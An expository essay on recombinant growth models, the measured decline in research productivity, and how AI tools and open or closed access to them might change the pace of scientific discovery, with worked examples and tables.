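# How AI-driven discovery affects the recombination of ideas and the pace of scientific progress

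## The argument and the concepts it needs

Recombination means making a new idea by joining existing ideas, methods or components. Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as "new combinations" in the 1930s, and many economists now treat recombination as the main way knowledge grows. If they are right, artificial intelligence (AI) is directly relevant to the pace of science, because a program that draws on the literature of many fields can suggest combinations that no single researcher would come across. Economists, mathematicians and AI companies disagree about how much faster science could go as a result, and about whether it matters who has the programs.

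Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describe two cases of recombination. Thomas Edison said that he arrived at the idea of a domestic electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. A century later, a fault in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror blurred its pictures, and scientists sharpened them with existing deblurring algorithms. Doctors then adopted the same algorithms for early screening. Economists call the difference between two combined ideas their distance. Astronomy and medical screening were much further apart than light bulbs and gas distribution, which were fairly close.

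### The case for putting AI in many hands

The argument runs as follows.

1. New ideas are mostly combinations of older ones.
2. The possible combinations far outnumber those that people can examine.
3. AI makes it cheaper to find promising combinations and to examine them.
4. People with different knowledge will try different combinations.
5. So cheap AI in many hands, with enough computing power to run it, should raise the pace of scientific progress.

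Some new ideas don't come from recombining old ones. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, whom Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote in *AI in Science* (2026), thought that discoverers work with new conceptions as well as new combinations of old ones. Surprising observations also start lines of research. A tool for recombining ideas would therefore help less in a field that is short of data or concepts than in one where the ideas exist but nobody has combined them.

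Even a few ideas can be combined in many ways. A set of A ideas contains 2^A − A − 1 different groups of two or more. Ten ideas give 1,013 groups, twenty give just over a million, and three hundred give about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if researchers only joined ideas in pairs, a million papers with one idea each would offer some 500 billion pairs. Nearly all of these would be worthless, which is why it is hard to find the useful ones.

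No one knows every idea that could be combined. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) assume that the share of knowledge a researcher can access shrinks as the total grows. For example, if each researcher can access the square root of the total, each can access 10 ideas when there are 100 (a tenth), and 100 ideas when there are 10,000 (a hundredth). Economists use the term "burden of knowledge" for the rising amount a researcher must learn before reaching the edge of a field.

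AI can help with both difficulties. A search tool can find the few papers, among millions, that are relevant to a biologist's experiment. A program trained on chemical data can predict which of an enormous number of possible molecules might work as a drug, so that a laboratory can test the likeliest ones first. The mathematician Freedman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians* that conversations with frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, often reveal a surprising amount of existing mathematics that might help with a problem.

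The case for broad access also depends on researchers knowing different things, and so having different hunches about where to look. Without those differences, one company with enough computers could in principle do the searching for everybody. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, published in July 2026, makes a similar argument, describing the company's strategy as "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention" but to let researchers pursue the questions they know best. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

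The argument has two weak points. First, people who know different things may still try the same combinations if they all ask the same model for advice. Second, a promising combination has to be worked out and tested before it contributes to progress. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argued that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to process ideas, not to generate them.

### If the strongest systems are private

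A critic can accept all four premises and still expect little from AI if its developers keep the best systems to themselves. A small staff would choose which problems those systems work on, and everyone else's knowledge of where to look would go unused. Fewer people could also build on the results. An outsider can read a published proof, but cannot rerun the system that found it, ask for a variant or try the system on a related problem. Economists call work that builds on an earlier result or tool follow-on research. In a recombinant view of science, much of the benefit of a discovery comes from follow-on research, because each new idea can be combined with others to produce more.

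*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations by mathematicians, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It was part of a wider dispute that year. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley (2026) asks whether a new golden age of research is arriving only "for some", thinking of a mathematician whose job at the AI company Anthropic includes access to its most advanced models and tools.

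This objection is stronger when a company keeps both a model and its results private. If the company withholds the model but publishes all the results, other researchers lose only the tool.

### Why one idea can serve everyone

Both arguments depend on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, prefers the phrase "infinitely usable" and gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once.

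Patents and trade secrets can keep people from using an idea, even though their use would take nothing from anyone else. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, separates nonrivalry, which is a fact about ideas, from excludability, which depends on institutions. In Romer's theory, exclusion creates the profits that lead entrepreneurs to look for ideas. An AI company can defend keeping a model private on the same ground. But exclusion can also prevent researchers from combining the idea with their own.

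An AI model is nonrival because it is a file of numbers that any number of people could copy. Compute, the processing power needed to train or run the model, is rival because a chip in use on one chemist's problem is unavailable to another chemist. The argument for broad access therefore has to include computing power as well as cheap AI, because a free copy of a large model is of little use to a laboratory that cannot run it.

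### The knowledge production function

A knowledge production function is a formula for how many new ideas come from given researchers, tools and existing knowledge. The standard version is:

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing ideas. The constant c measures how good researchers and their tools are at producing new ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them find the same things. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. As Jones explains, a φ above zero means that past discoveries make researchers more productive, while a φ below zero means they make new ideas harder to generate.

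It matters a great deal whether φ equals 1, as Romer assumed in 1990, or is smaller, as in Jones's own models. In an example with a fixed number of researchers, both cases start with 100 ideas and an initial rate of 2 new ones a year.

| Stock of ideas | φ = 1: new ideas per year | φ = 1: growth rate | φ = 0.5: new ideas per year | φ = 0.5: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 2 | 2% |
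| 400 | 8 | 2% | 4 | 1% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 2% | 8 | 0.5% |

With φ at 1, the same researchers keep knowledge growing at 2% a year forever. With φ at 0.5, they find more ideas each year, but the stock of knowledge grows faster in percentage terms than their yearly output, so its growth rate falls by half each time the stock quadruples. To hold growth at 2%, the world would have to keep adding researchers or improving their tools.

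People can look at the same numbers and disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find, because they can measure productivity in different ways. Jones defines research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by research effort, which falls in the last column of the table. Agrawal and colleagues point out that new ideas per scientist is arguably the more natural measure, and this rises from 2 to 8 in the second-to-last column for the same group of people.

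Suppose AI doubles c once and then stops improving. If φ is 1, growth rises from 2% to 4% and stays there, a change that Agrawal and colleagues would call transformational. If φ is 0.5, growth also rises to 4%, but it falls back to 2% by the time the stock reaches 400. The stock still reaches 400 in 50 years instead of 100. A forecast of "faster science" can therefore mean either a permanent rise in the growth rate or a temporary one.

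The parts of the argument also correspond to terms in the formula. Easier search raises c. AI systems that do whole research jobs effectively add to R. If everybody follows the same model's suggestions, duplication rises and λ falls. Privacy is harder to place, because in the standard function every researcher can draw on all of A. When companies keep results to themselves, outsiders can draw on only part of it.

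### Three kinds of AI in science

*Specialised predictors* learn from one kind of data and perform one kind of task. AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Others propose candidates, such as molecules that should bind to a given protein.

*General language models*, such as ChatGPT, take in and produce text on almost any subject. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. They found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.

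*Agents* carry out many steps with little supervision. They are usually built around a language model and may also use specialised predictors. OpenAI's Codex writes and debugs code and analyses data sets. Google's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses. R&D World, citing Google, reports that one run took two days.

These systems enter research at different points. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages. In their example of a drug search, a team notices that no known molecule binds to a malfunctioning protein (the question). It works out what sort of molecule might bind and what would count as success (the idea), draws up particular candidates (the design), and measures in the laboratory whether they bind (the test). Predictors have so far helped most at the design stage. Language models can help raise questions and suggest ideas, and agents can carry a project from one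 stage to the next as long as the work stays on a computer. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, overall productivity is the four stages' productivities multiplied together, so a stage that goes badly lowers the productivity of the whole process even if the others go well.

### Four degrees of access

A *withheld* model is one that its developer uses internally but does not offer to the public. Outsiders learn of it through the results the developer chooses to announce.

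When a developer *sells a model as a service*, the model stays on the developer's machines, and customers send it questions and get answers. The developer sets the price and the limits on use, and can change or retire the model. Price alone shuts some researchers out. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a senior mathematician, says in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026) that she has no professional AI account, and argues that every mathematical paper should state what resources its author had.

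Some companies make a model *free to selected users* but still decide who gets access and on what terms. OpenAI's programme of July 2026 promised free accounts to 100,000 researchers, at first only at recognised universities with high research activity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the company had raised the figure to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide, with 50,000 new places on a first-come, first-served basis. It had also cut the number of collaborators each recipient could bring in from four to two.

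An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Users can modify it, keep a copy indefinitely and repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, but they have to obtain the computing power to run it.

### Papers, solved problems and progress

People who say that AI is speeding up science may mean more papers, more solved problems, or faster progress in what people understand or can do. Papers are the easiest to count but the weakest guide to the pace of science, since AI reduces the work of writing them whether or not they contain anything useful. Jones treats ideas as proportional improvements in productivity, A, so in that framework papers that improve nothing do not raise A. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field,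 most often because it gets research tasks done faster. But doing tasks faster raises the rate of discovery only if those tasks were holding it back.

A solved problem is firmer evidence, though its value depends on what people can do with the solution. In medicine, a treatment can be progress before anyone understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Many mathematicians expect progress to bring understanding. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) calls understanding the mathematician's "prime directive" and would welcome a new idea from a language model as a source of pride for the whole field. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines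 make the discoveries. He sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

The difference matters in practice because, as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* notes, AI can now produce arguments that the person who asked for them cannot understand or verify. If such a proof is correct, it settles the problem, and other mathematicians can cite the theorem at once. But they cannot reuse the ideas in the proof until someone works out what those ideas are.

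## Combinatorial growth models and the slowdown in research productivity, 1998–2023

Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1870. If researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, discovery should instead keep getting faster, because each success adds raw material for the next. Economists have two main explanations for the steady growth. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, people don't have the resources to test more than a small fraction of the possible combinations. In Charles Jones's 2023 model, better combinations become so rare that researchers must search through a rapidly growing number of candidates to keep growth steady. The two models imply very different values for a cheap search tool, and the best-known measurements of research productivity fit Jones's model better.

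### Weitzman's pairs

Weitzman based his model on agricultural research stations, where breeders cross existing plant varieties in the hope of a better one. In the model, people pair every idea with every other, spend money to find out which pairs succeed, and add those to the stock of ideas available for pairing. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, repeats Weitzman's example of the search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of the lamp before one worked. Other people could then combine the bulb with a desk stand or a car.

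A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 give 499,500, so ten times as many ideas make about a hundred times as many pairs. People have already tried some of these pairs, and only the untried ones can yield anything new. *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) restates Weitzman's equation, in which the number of new ideas in each period is the number of newly possible pairs multiplied by the probability that a pair succeeds.

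The essay's example starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. Extended to seven rounds, with fractions of an idea rounded down, it gives the following results.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
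| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

This looks like ordinary growth for four rounds, but by the sixth, each round's discoveries outnumber everything found before. Weitzman remarked in passing that a long slow stretch followed by an explosion resembles the actual history of innovation. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman argued in 2019 that even people who tinker at random will eventually reach the steep part of the curve, so an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere.

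The explosion stops when people can no longer pay for the tests. If testing each pair costs $1 million, the sixth round costs $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of America's 2020 GDP of $21 trillion, and the seventh costs $153 trillion. Real inventions are already numerous enough to reach this limit. The US patent office sorts them into more than 150,000 subclasses, which form about 11 billion pairs. Testing every pair at the same price would take more than 500 years of American GDP.

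Weitzman wrote this limit into the formula for new knowledge:

new ideas = H × π(J/H)

H is the number of new pairs, J is the amount spent on testing them, and π is the probability that a pair succeeds. That probability rises with J/H, the spending per pair, though each extra dollar raises it less than the one before.

In a made-up example, π is x/(10 + x), where x is the spending per pair, and the budget is fixed at 100. With 10 pairs, each gets 10, half succeed, and researchers get 5 new ideas. With 100 pairs they get 9.1, with 1,000 they get 9.9, and with 10,000 they get 9.99. The total never reaches 10, however many pairs there are. If the budget doubles to 200, 10,000 pairs yield almost 20 new ideas. When pairs are plentiful, H drops out of the formula, and the number of new ideas depends only on how much people spend and how productive that spending is.

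Output cannot grow faster than knowledge for long, and in this phase knowledge cannot grow faster than the output that pays for research, so both settle at the same steady growth rate. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, show that this also happens when people choose how much to spend on research, whereas Weitzman had fixed the share. They also find that an economy that starts with too little capital may never grow.

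Weitzman therefore placed the limit on growth in people's capacity to process ideas. Although this is a theory of recombination, the combinations end up having no effect on the growth rate, which Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, calls "somewhat disappointing and puzzling". The steady rate also depends on the assumption that a dollar of testing buys the same amount of useful knowledge however much people already know. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine as they accumulate, or go to infinity if they become easier to combine.

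### Evidence that research productivity has fallen

In the long run of Weitzman's model, spending a given share of income on research sustains a given growth rate indefinitely. Because wages rise along with the economy, that share pays for a constant number of researchers. The model therefore implies that a constant number of researchers should be able to keep knowledge growing at a constant rate, a prediction economists can test.

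*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) summarises a 2009 study by Benjamin Jones, which found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams were growing. He attributed both to the burden of knowledge. Starting later leaves less time for original work. A scientist who stops at 65 has 35 years for it after starting at 30, but 30 years after starting at 35. Specialisation also makes it harder to recombine ideas, because a chemist who knows two ideas can join them alone, but two specialists who know one each have to find each other first.

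Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measure the decline in research productivity directly. In each case they study, they calculate productivity by dividing growth by research effort. They count effort as an effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the average income of college-educated men. A company that spends $10 million when that income is $20,000 counts as having 500 researchers. If it later spends $100 million when the income is $100,000, it counts as having 1,000, so its research effort has only doubled while its spending has risen tenfold. The method also counts spending on equipment as additional researchers, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers as long as they earn less.

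The best-known case studied by Bloom, Jones and colleagues is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. This is about 35% a year with continuous compounding, a rate the researchers treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Effort rose by a factor of 18 while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to maintain that growth. The version of the study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 keeps chips as its main example.

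The other cases point the same way.

| Area | What counts as output | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | Growth of total factor productivity (output for given labour and capital) | 5.1% |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Growth in yields | About 5% |
| Cancer and heart disease | Reductions in mortality | About 5% |

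Across the whole economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed by a factor of a little less than two, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The data for individual companies are rougher, but Bloom and colleagues found a decline in more than 85% of the companies they sampled, averaging around 10% a year.

### Objections to the measurement

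Critics have asked why steady percentage growth should be the standard. One of them, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, adds that it is no surprise if new inventions do less for people who are already much richer. The choice of standard greatly changes the measured productivity. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If output means transistors added in a year, each effective researcher was producing about 165,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971.

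Bloom and his co-authors partly concede this point, writing that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The percentage measure makes sense for forecasting living standards, because economists measure their growth in percentages too. It is much less clearly the right way to judge whether scientists are finding as much as they used to.

Another objection is that growth in the variety of products can make research productivity appear to fall. Imagine 100 researchers spread over ten products, and later 1,000 researchers spread over 100. Each product still has ten people working on it and improves at the old rate. In total, there are ten times as many researchers and no extra growth, so research productivity appears to have fallen tenfold even though research has become no harder. This is why the study looks at single products such as chips and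 corn. The opposite objection is that research productivity may fall in every product line while inventors keep opening new ones, as they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors. In that case, research productivity should have held steady for the whole economy, but it fell 41-fold.

Duplication could also account for some of the decline. The study sets λ, the exponent that allows for duplication, at 1. With λ at 0.75, research productivity for chips falls about 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and at 0.5 it falls about 4-fold. The researchers chose 1 partly because wages already correct for less talented recruits, and partly because nobody agrees on another value. They note that even halving the growth of research effort would leave productivity falling.

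The remaining doubts are about how research effort is measured. If the early figures leave out companies that have since disappeared, research effort will seem to have grown more than it did. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" therefore includes firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Its estimates of the fall in research productivity for chips still range from 8-fold to 352-fold. The lower estimate counts only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, while the higher one counts only Intel and AMD. The higher estimate is so large mostly because it leaves out firms that were important early on. Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its research grew much faster than the industry's as a whole. The choice of deflator matters much less, and dividing spending by GDP per person gives similar results.

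The evidence that research productivity fell looks solid, but the size of the decline is uncertain. We cannot infer the cause from the numbers, because a longer apprenticeship, more duplication and a real shortage of good combinations would all produce the same falling ratio. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because the industry rapidly expanded its research and used up the easier improvements.

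### The best of many combinations

Weitzman sorted combinations into useful and useless, whereas Jones assigns each one a productivity and assumes that people use only the best they have found. Candles and light bulbs both give light, but most of the bulb's value comes from being better than the candle. Growth then depends on how quickly the best combination improves as people examine more of them.

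The answer depends on how rare very good combinations are. Let P(x) be the probability that a combination has a productivity above x, and let Z be the best productivity among K independently drawn combinations. All K fall below x with probability (1 − P(x))^K. Jones calculates how likely K × P(Z) is to be at least some number m. This happens when P(Z) is at least m/K, which means that every draw fell below the level that only a fraction m/K of combinations exceed. The probability is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows, whatever the shape of P. So for large K, K × P(Z) is a random number that averages about 1, and the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1 in K.

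Weather records work the same way. After 1,000 days of measurements in a town with no seasons and no warming trend, tomorrow has about one chance in 1,000 of being the hottest day yet.

The simplest case is an exponential tail, where P(x) = e^(−x), so that each extra unit of productivity makes a combination about 2.7 times rarer. Setting K × e^(−Z) equal to the random number, ε, and solving for Z gives:

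Z = ln K − ln ε

The second term averages about 0.6 however large K is, so apart from random variation, the best of K draws grows like the natural logarithm of K. That logarithm is about 6.9 for a thousand draws, 13.8 for a million and 20.7 for a billion.

Progress is hard to sustain when the best combination improves only with the logarithm of K, the total number of combinations examined. If researchers double K every year, the best combination improves by 0.69 units every year. That is 10% growth when its value is 6.9 but only 1% when its value is 69, and the rate keeps falling. Steady percentage growth requires ln K to grow by a steady percentage.

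Recombination can sustain steady productivity growth. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes if cooks can include or leave out each one. When researchers have evaluated all of these recipes, the best productivity is about 0.69 × N, so if N grows by 2% a year, productivity does too. Sustaining that 2% takes more and more effort. Going from 100 ingredients to 102 multiplies the number of recipes by four, while going from 1,000 to 1,020 multiplies it by about a million.

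In Jones's full model, the number of ingredients grows only as fast as the growing population of researchers allows. Economic growth is steady while research effort keeps rising, so research productivity falls, as it does in the measurements by Bloom and his co-authors. The number of possible combinations still grows explosively, but this only offsets the growing scarcity of improvements.

### What a thousand times more tests would buy

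With an exponential tail, examining 1,000 times as many combinations adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, to the best draw. This gain is proportionally smaller the more combinations have already been examined. A laboratory that had tried 1,000 combinations and now tries a million doubles its best result, from 6.9 to 13.8. An economy that had already evaluated 2^100 combinations raises its best result from 69.3 to 76.2, a gain of about 10%, which equals about five years of progress at 2% annual growth.

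If the tool multiplies the number of combinations searched by a constant factor of 1,000, it produces a one-time gain. Productivity stays 6.9 units above where it would have been, but that gain shrinks relative to the total, and is worth a twentieth of it by the time the economy has worked through 200 ingredients. To keep growth one percentage point higher, the multiple has to keep rising, by larger and larger factors. In the first year, when the best combination has a productivity of 69, the extra percentage point requires searching only twice as many combinations. Once the best reaches 690, it requires searching 1,000 times as many in a single year.

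A tool that guides the search can have the same effect as one that speeds it up. If a program could reliably pick out the 1% of candidates that includes all the best ones, a laboratory that tested 1,000 of the program's picks would do as well as one that tested 100,000 candidates at random. In this model, that adds 4.6 units.

These figures all assume an exponential tail. Jones works out how the best draw grows for a range of other distributions, so we can compare what a thousandfold larger search would achieve for each one, again starting from 2^100 combinations.

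| Distribution of productivity, thinnest tail first | Best draw grows roughly like | Gain from 1,000 times more draws | Growth if the number of ingredients rises steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | About 2% | Slows towards zero |
| Normal | √(2 ln K) | About 5% | Steady, at half the rate of ingredients |
| Exponential | ln K | About 10% | Steady, at the rate of ingredients |
| Lognormal (standard deviation of logs = 1) | e^√(2 ln K) | About 80% | Accelerates |
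| Pareto (exponent 3) | K^(1/3) | Tenfold | Explodes |

A Pareto tail is a fat tail, the kind that describes city sizes and large fortunes. In the table's example, a combination twice as productive as another is eight times rarer, however productive the other is. Trying a thousand times as many combinations therefore makes the best one ten times as productive, whether researchers have already tried a million or 2^100. Thin tails fall off much faster. In a standard normal distribution, half of combinations have a productivity above 0 and one in six above 1, but fewer than one in three million above 5.

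Romer's result, in which a constant number of researchers keeps growth going forever, returns if the distribution has a fat enough tail. Jones shows that the chance of exceeding x would have to fall only in proportion to 1/ln x. Four draws from such a distribution have a better than 20% chance of including a value above 60 million. The distribution would also imply far more inequality in firm size than we observe. Jones uses it to illustrate the method and doesn't claim that the world works this way.

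So the same search tool can yield anything from almost no improvement to a tenfold one, depending on a distribution that nobody has observed directly.

### Which tail, and who does the testing?

Jones's evidence on the shape of the tail is indirect and comes from comparing his model with Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, in which the tail is Pareto and the number of draws grows exponentially. In Kortum's model, breakthroughs are large and a constant number each year is enough for steady growth, whereas in Jones's they are small, so their number has to keep rising.

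Patent counts seemed to support Kortum's model when he published it. American inventors had received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 they were receiving 186,000 a year, and the patent office was granting 390,000 in all. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this increase would have raised the rate of economic growth eightfold, and nothing like that has happened. Patents also rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before the legal changes usually thought to have inflated the later numbers. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which a group of economists identified from their text, grew more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

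That count collapsed during the Second World War, however, and was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Jones admits that none of these measures is very good. They make a very fat tail unlikely for the economy as a whole, but they cannot distinguish an exponential tail from a normal one, and a single field might differ from the average. Teng, an economist at Yale, also raises the open question of whether more recombination sustains progress or crowds out fundamentally new ideas.

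There is better evidence that inventors do recombine existing technologies. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, whom Jones cites, found that the share of American patents based on a new combination rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

A harder problem for Jones is that nobody could examine 2^100 recipes, more than a million trillion trillion. He replies that only good ideas take time. At one of Paul Romer's early seminars, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations aren't like chicken ice cream, which people can dismiss without making it. Chess grandmasters similarly ignore most possible moves. Jones also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that sterile combinations "do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor".

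If Jones is right about this, people can already search combinations very effectively in their heads, and the tests that cost money are a small final stage. If he is wrong and every combination costs something to rule out, steady growth is impossible in his model. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that research budgets can grow exponentially at best, while the number of combinations to be tested has to grow faster than that. Progress would then slow as knowledge accumulated. The essay suggests that this will happen eventually, once the world is too complicated for anyone to sort through in their head.

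In an earlier draft of *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) considered what would happen if each new recipe also became an ingredient. The number of possible recipes would grow faster still, but people would be no better at judging them. Jones calls the ability to evaluate ideas "the decisive constraint", and he and Weitzman agree on this point.

The assumption that draws are independent is also doubtful. Two recipes that share nine ingredients out of ten will often be about equally good, so testing a thousand variations on a known recipe provides less new information than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Jones expects his results to hold if this similarity in quality falls quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients. The similarity is useful for AI, because a program can use tested combinations to predict which untested ones are promising only if similar recipes tend to give similar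 results.

Thin tails also weaken the incentive to search. With an exponential tail, the best combination is on average one unit better than the second best, no matter how many combinations people have tried. That lead is about 13% after 1,000 draws but only about 1.4% after 2^100. If a company can charge only for its advantage over the second-best combination, its profit from finding the best one shrinks, and it has less reason to look. Jones takes this as a sign that economists need a richer theory of profits, since he also shows that the best possible allocation of resources would keep growth going.

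### What cheaper search does in each model

In Weitzman's model, the effect of AI depends heavily on whether it suggests combinations or tests them. In the earlier example, with a budget of 100 and 10,000 untried pairs, a program that suggests another 10,000 pairs raises the number of new ideas from 9.990 to 9.995, whereas one that halves the cost of testing raises it to almost 20.

Cheaper testing also permanently raises the growth rate. Tsur and Zemel give Weitzman's formula for long-run growth, which depends on the shares of income that go to research and to capital, and on how much knowledge a unit of research spending buys when pairs are plentiful. If knowledge and labour together account for two-thirds of production, a standard assumption, halving the cost of testing raises a growth rate of 2% to about 3.2%. The rate can rise further if people respond by investing more as well. With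 a discount rate of 2% and a common assumption about people's willingness to postpone consumption, Tsur and Zemel's version of the model gives about 3.8%. Cheaper testing could also start growth in an economy where research had been too expensive to be worth doing.

The record since the 1930s makes such a lasting effect hard to believe. Weitzman's long-run result requires constant research productivity, but Bloom and his co-authors found it falling in nearly every case they examined.

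In Jones's model the effect is temporary, but its size depends on what the AI speeds up. A program that searches 1,000 times as many recipes made from the same 100 ingredients raises productivity by a tenth, while one that lets researchers take in new ingredients twice as fast raises it far more. In the simplest version of the model, where past work makes the next ingredient neither easier nor harder to evaluate, the economy ends up with twice as many ingredients as it would otherwise have had at the same date, and with an exponential tail its productivity is twice as high. Doubling the ingredients from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of possible recipes by 2^100, which is far more than 1,000. Bringing an unfamiliar method or material into a field can therefore be worth more than an exhaustive search through the familiar ones.

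In Jones's model, better AI tools raise growth for a while, but it eventually returns to its old rate, which depends on how fast the number of researchers is growing. Growth would stay higher only if the tools kept improving, or if AI systems counted as researchers and multiplied faster than people do.

At the measured decline of 5.1% a year, research productivity halves in about 14 years, so a technology that doubled it once would undo about 14 years of decline. The benefit would probably last less than 14 years, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster.

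## What earlier research tools showed about open and closed access, 1991–2020

Weitzman and Jones both assume that every researcher can draw on the whole stock of ideas. In practice, owners close off part of it with patents, contracts or high prices. Economists have studied several cases in which closed research tools, such as laboratory mice, gene sequences and satellite images, suddenly became easier to access. Follow-on research usually grew. The main exception is patents on human genes, which seem to have had little effect on it.

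### The arithmetic of closure

A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If a company closes access to 20 of them, outsiders have 80 left, which make 3,160 pairs. They lose a fifth of the ideas but 36% of the pairs, because closing either idea in a pair makes the pair unavailable. The percentage lost is higher for combinations of three or more ideas.

| Ideas joined | Combinations of 100 ideas | Combinations of 80 ideas | Loss |
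|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 3,160 | 36% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 82,160 | 49% |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 24,040,016 | 68% |

Of the 1,790 missing pairs, 190 join two closed ideas and 1,600 join a closed idea to an open one. The company can still try all of these because it also knows the public ideas, but only with its own staff. If two companies instead own ten closed ideas each, 100 pairs need one idea from each company, and nobody can try those unless the two companies make a deal.

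How much harm losing these combinations does depends on the growth model. In Weitzman's model, people lack the resources to test most pairs properly, so losing some makes little difference. In the earlier example with a testing budget of 100, going from 4,950 pairs to 3,160 lowers the number of new ideas from 9.98 to 9.97. In Jones's model with an exponential tail, the best recipe gets worse in proportion to the share of ingredients closed, so the best from 80 ingredients is 20% worse than the best from 100. Both calculations treat all ideas as equally promising, so they understate the damage from closing a tool that many experiments need.

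### Rewarding the first inventor without blocking the next

Opening everything would reduce the harm that closure does, but it could also weaken the reward for inventing. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, explained that almost all technical progress builds on earlier inventions, so the law has to reward the first inventor for providing a foundation and still leave enough for the people who improve on it.

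Suppose a first invention costs $6 million and is worth $5 million by itself. It enables an improvement that costs another $6 million and is worth $10 million. Together they are worth $15 million and cost $12 million, so society should want both. If the first inventor earns nothing from the improvement, he loses $1 million, so he never starts. If the two inventors agree in advance to split the improvement's $4 million profit, both come out ahead. But if they bargain only after the second inventor has spent her $6 million, an even split of the $10 million leaves her with a $1 million loss. She can foresee this, so she doesn't start.

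Inventors seldom make licensing deals before the research, although Jerry Green and Scotchmer argued in 1995 that they always would. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, cites a finding that companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agreed only 23% of their licences that early. One difficulty is that the owner doesn't know how much the other side's research will cost and may ask for too much.

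Another complication is that one idea can lead in many directions, and nobody knows in advance which are worth following. This is central to the theory in *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009). An owner who charges for access may put off the person with the best use for the idea. Openness can even raise the first inventor's expected earnings. Suppose an idea would earn its inventor $100,000 if a suitable researcher took it up, and the chance of that was 50%. If openness cut the inventor's earnings to $80,000 but raised the chance to 80%, the expected earnings would rise from $50,000 to $64,000.

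### New users and new directions

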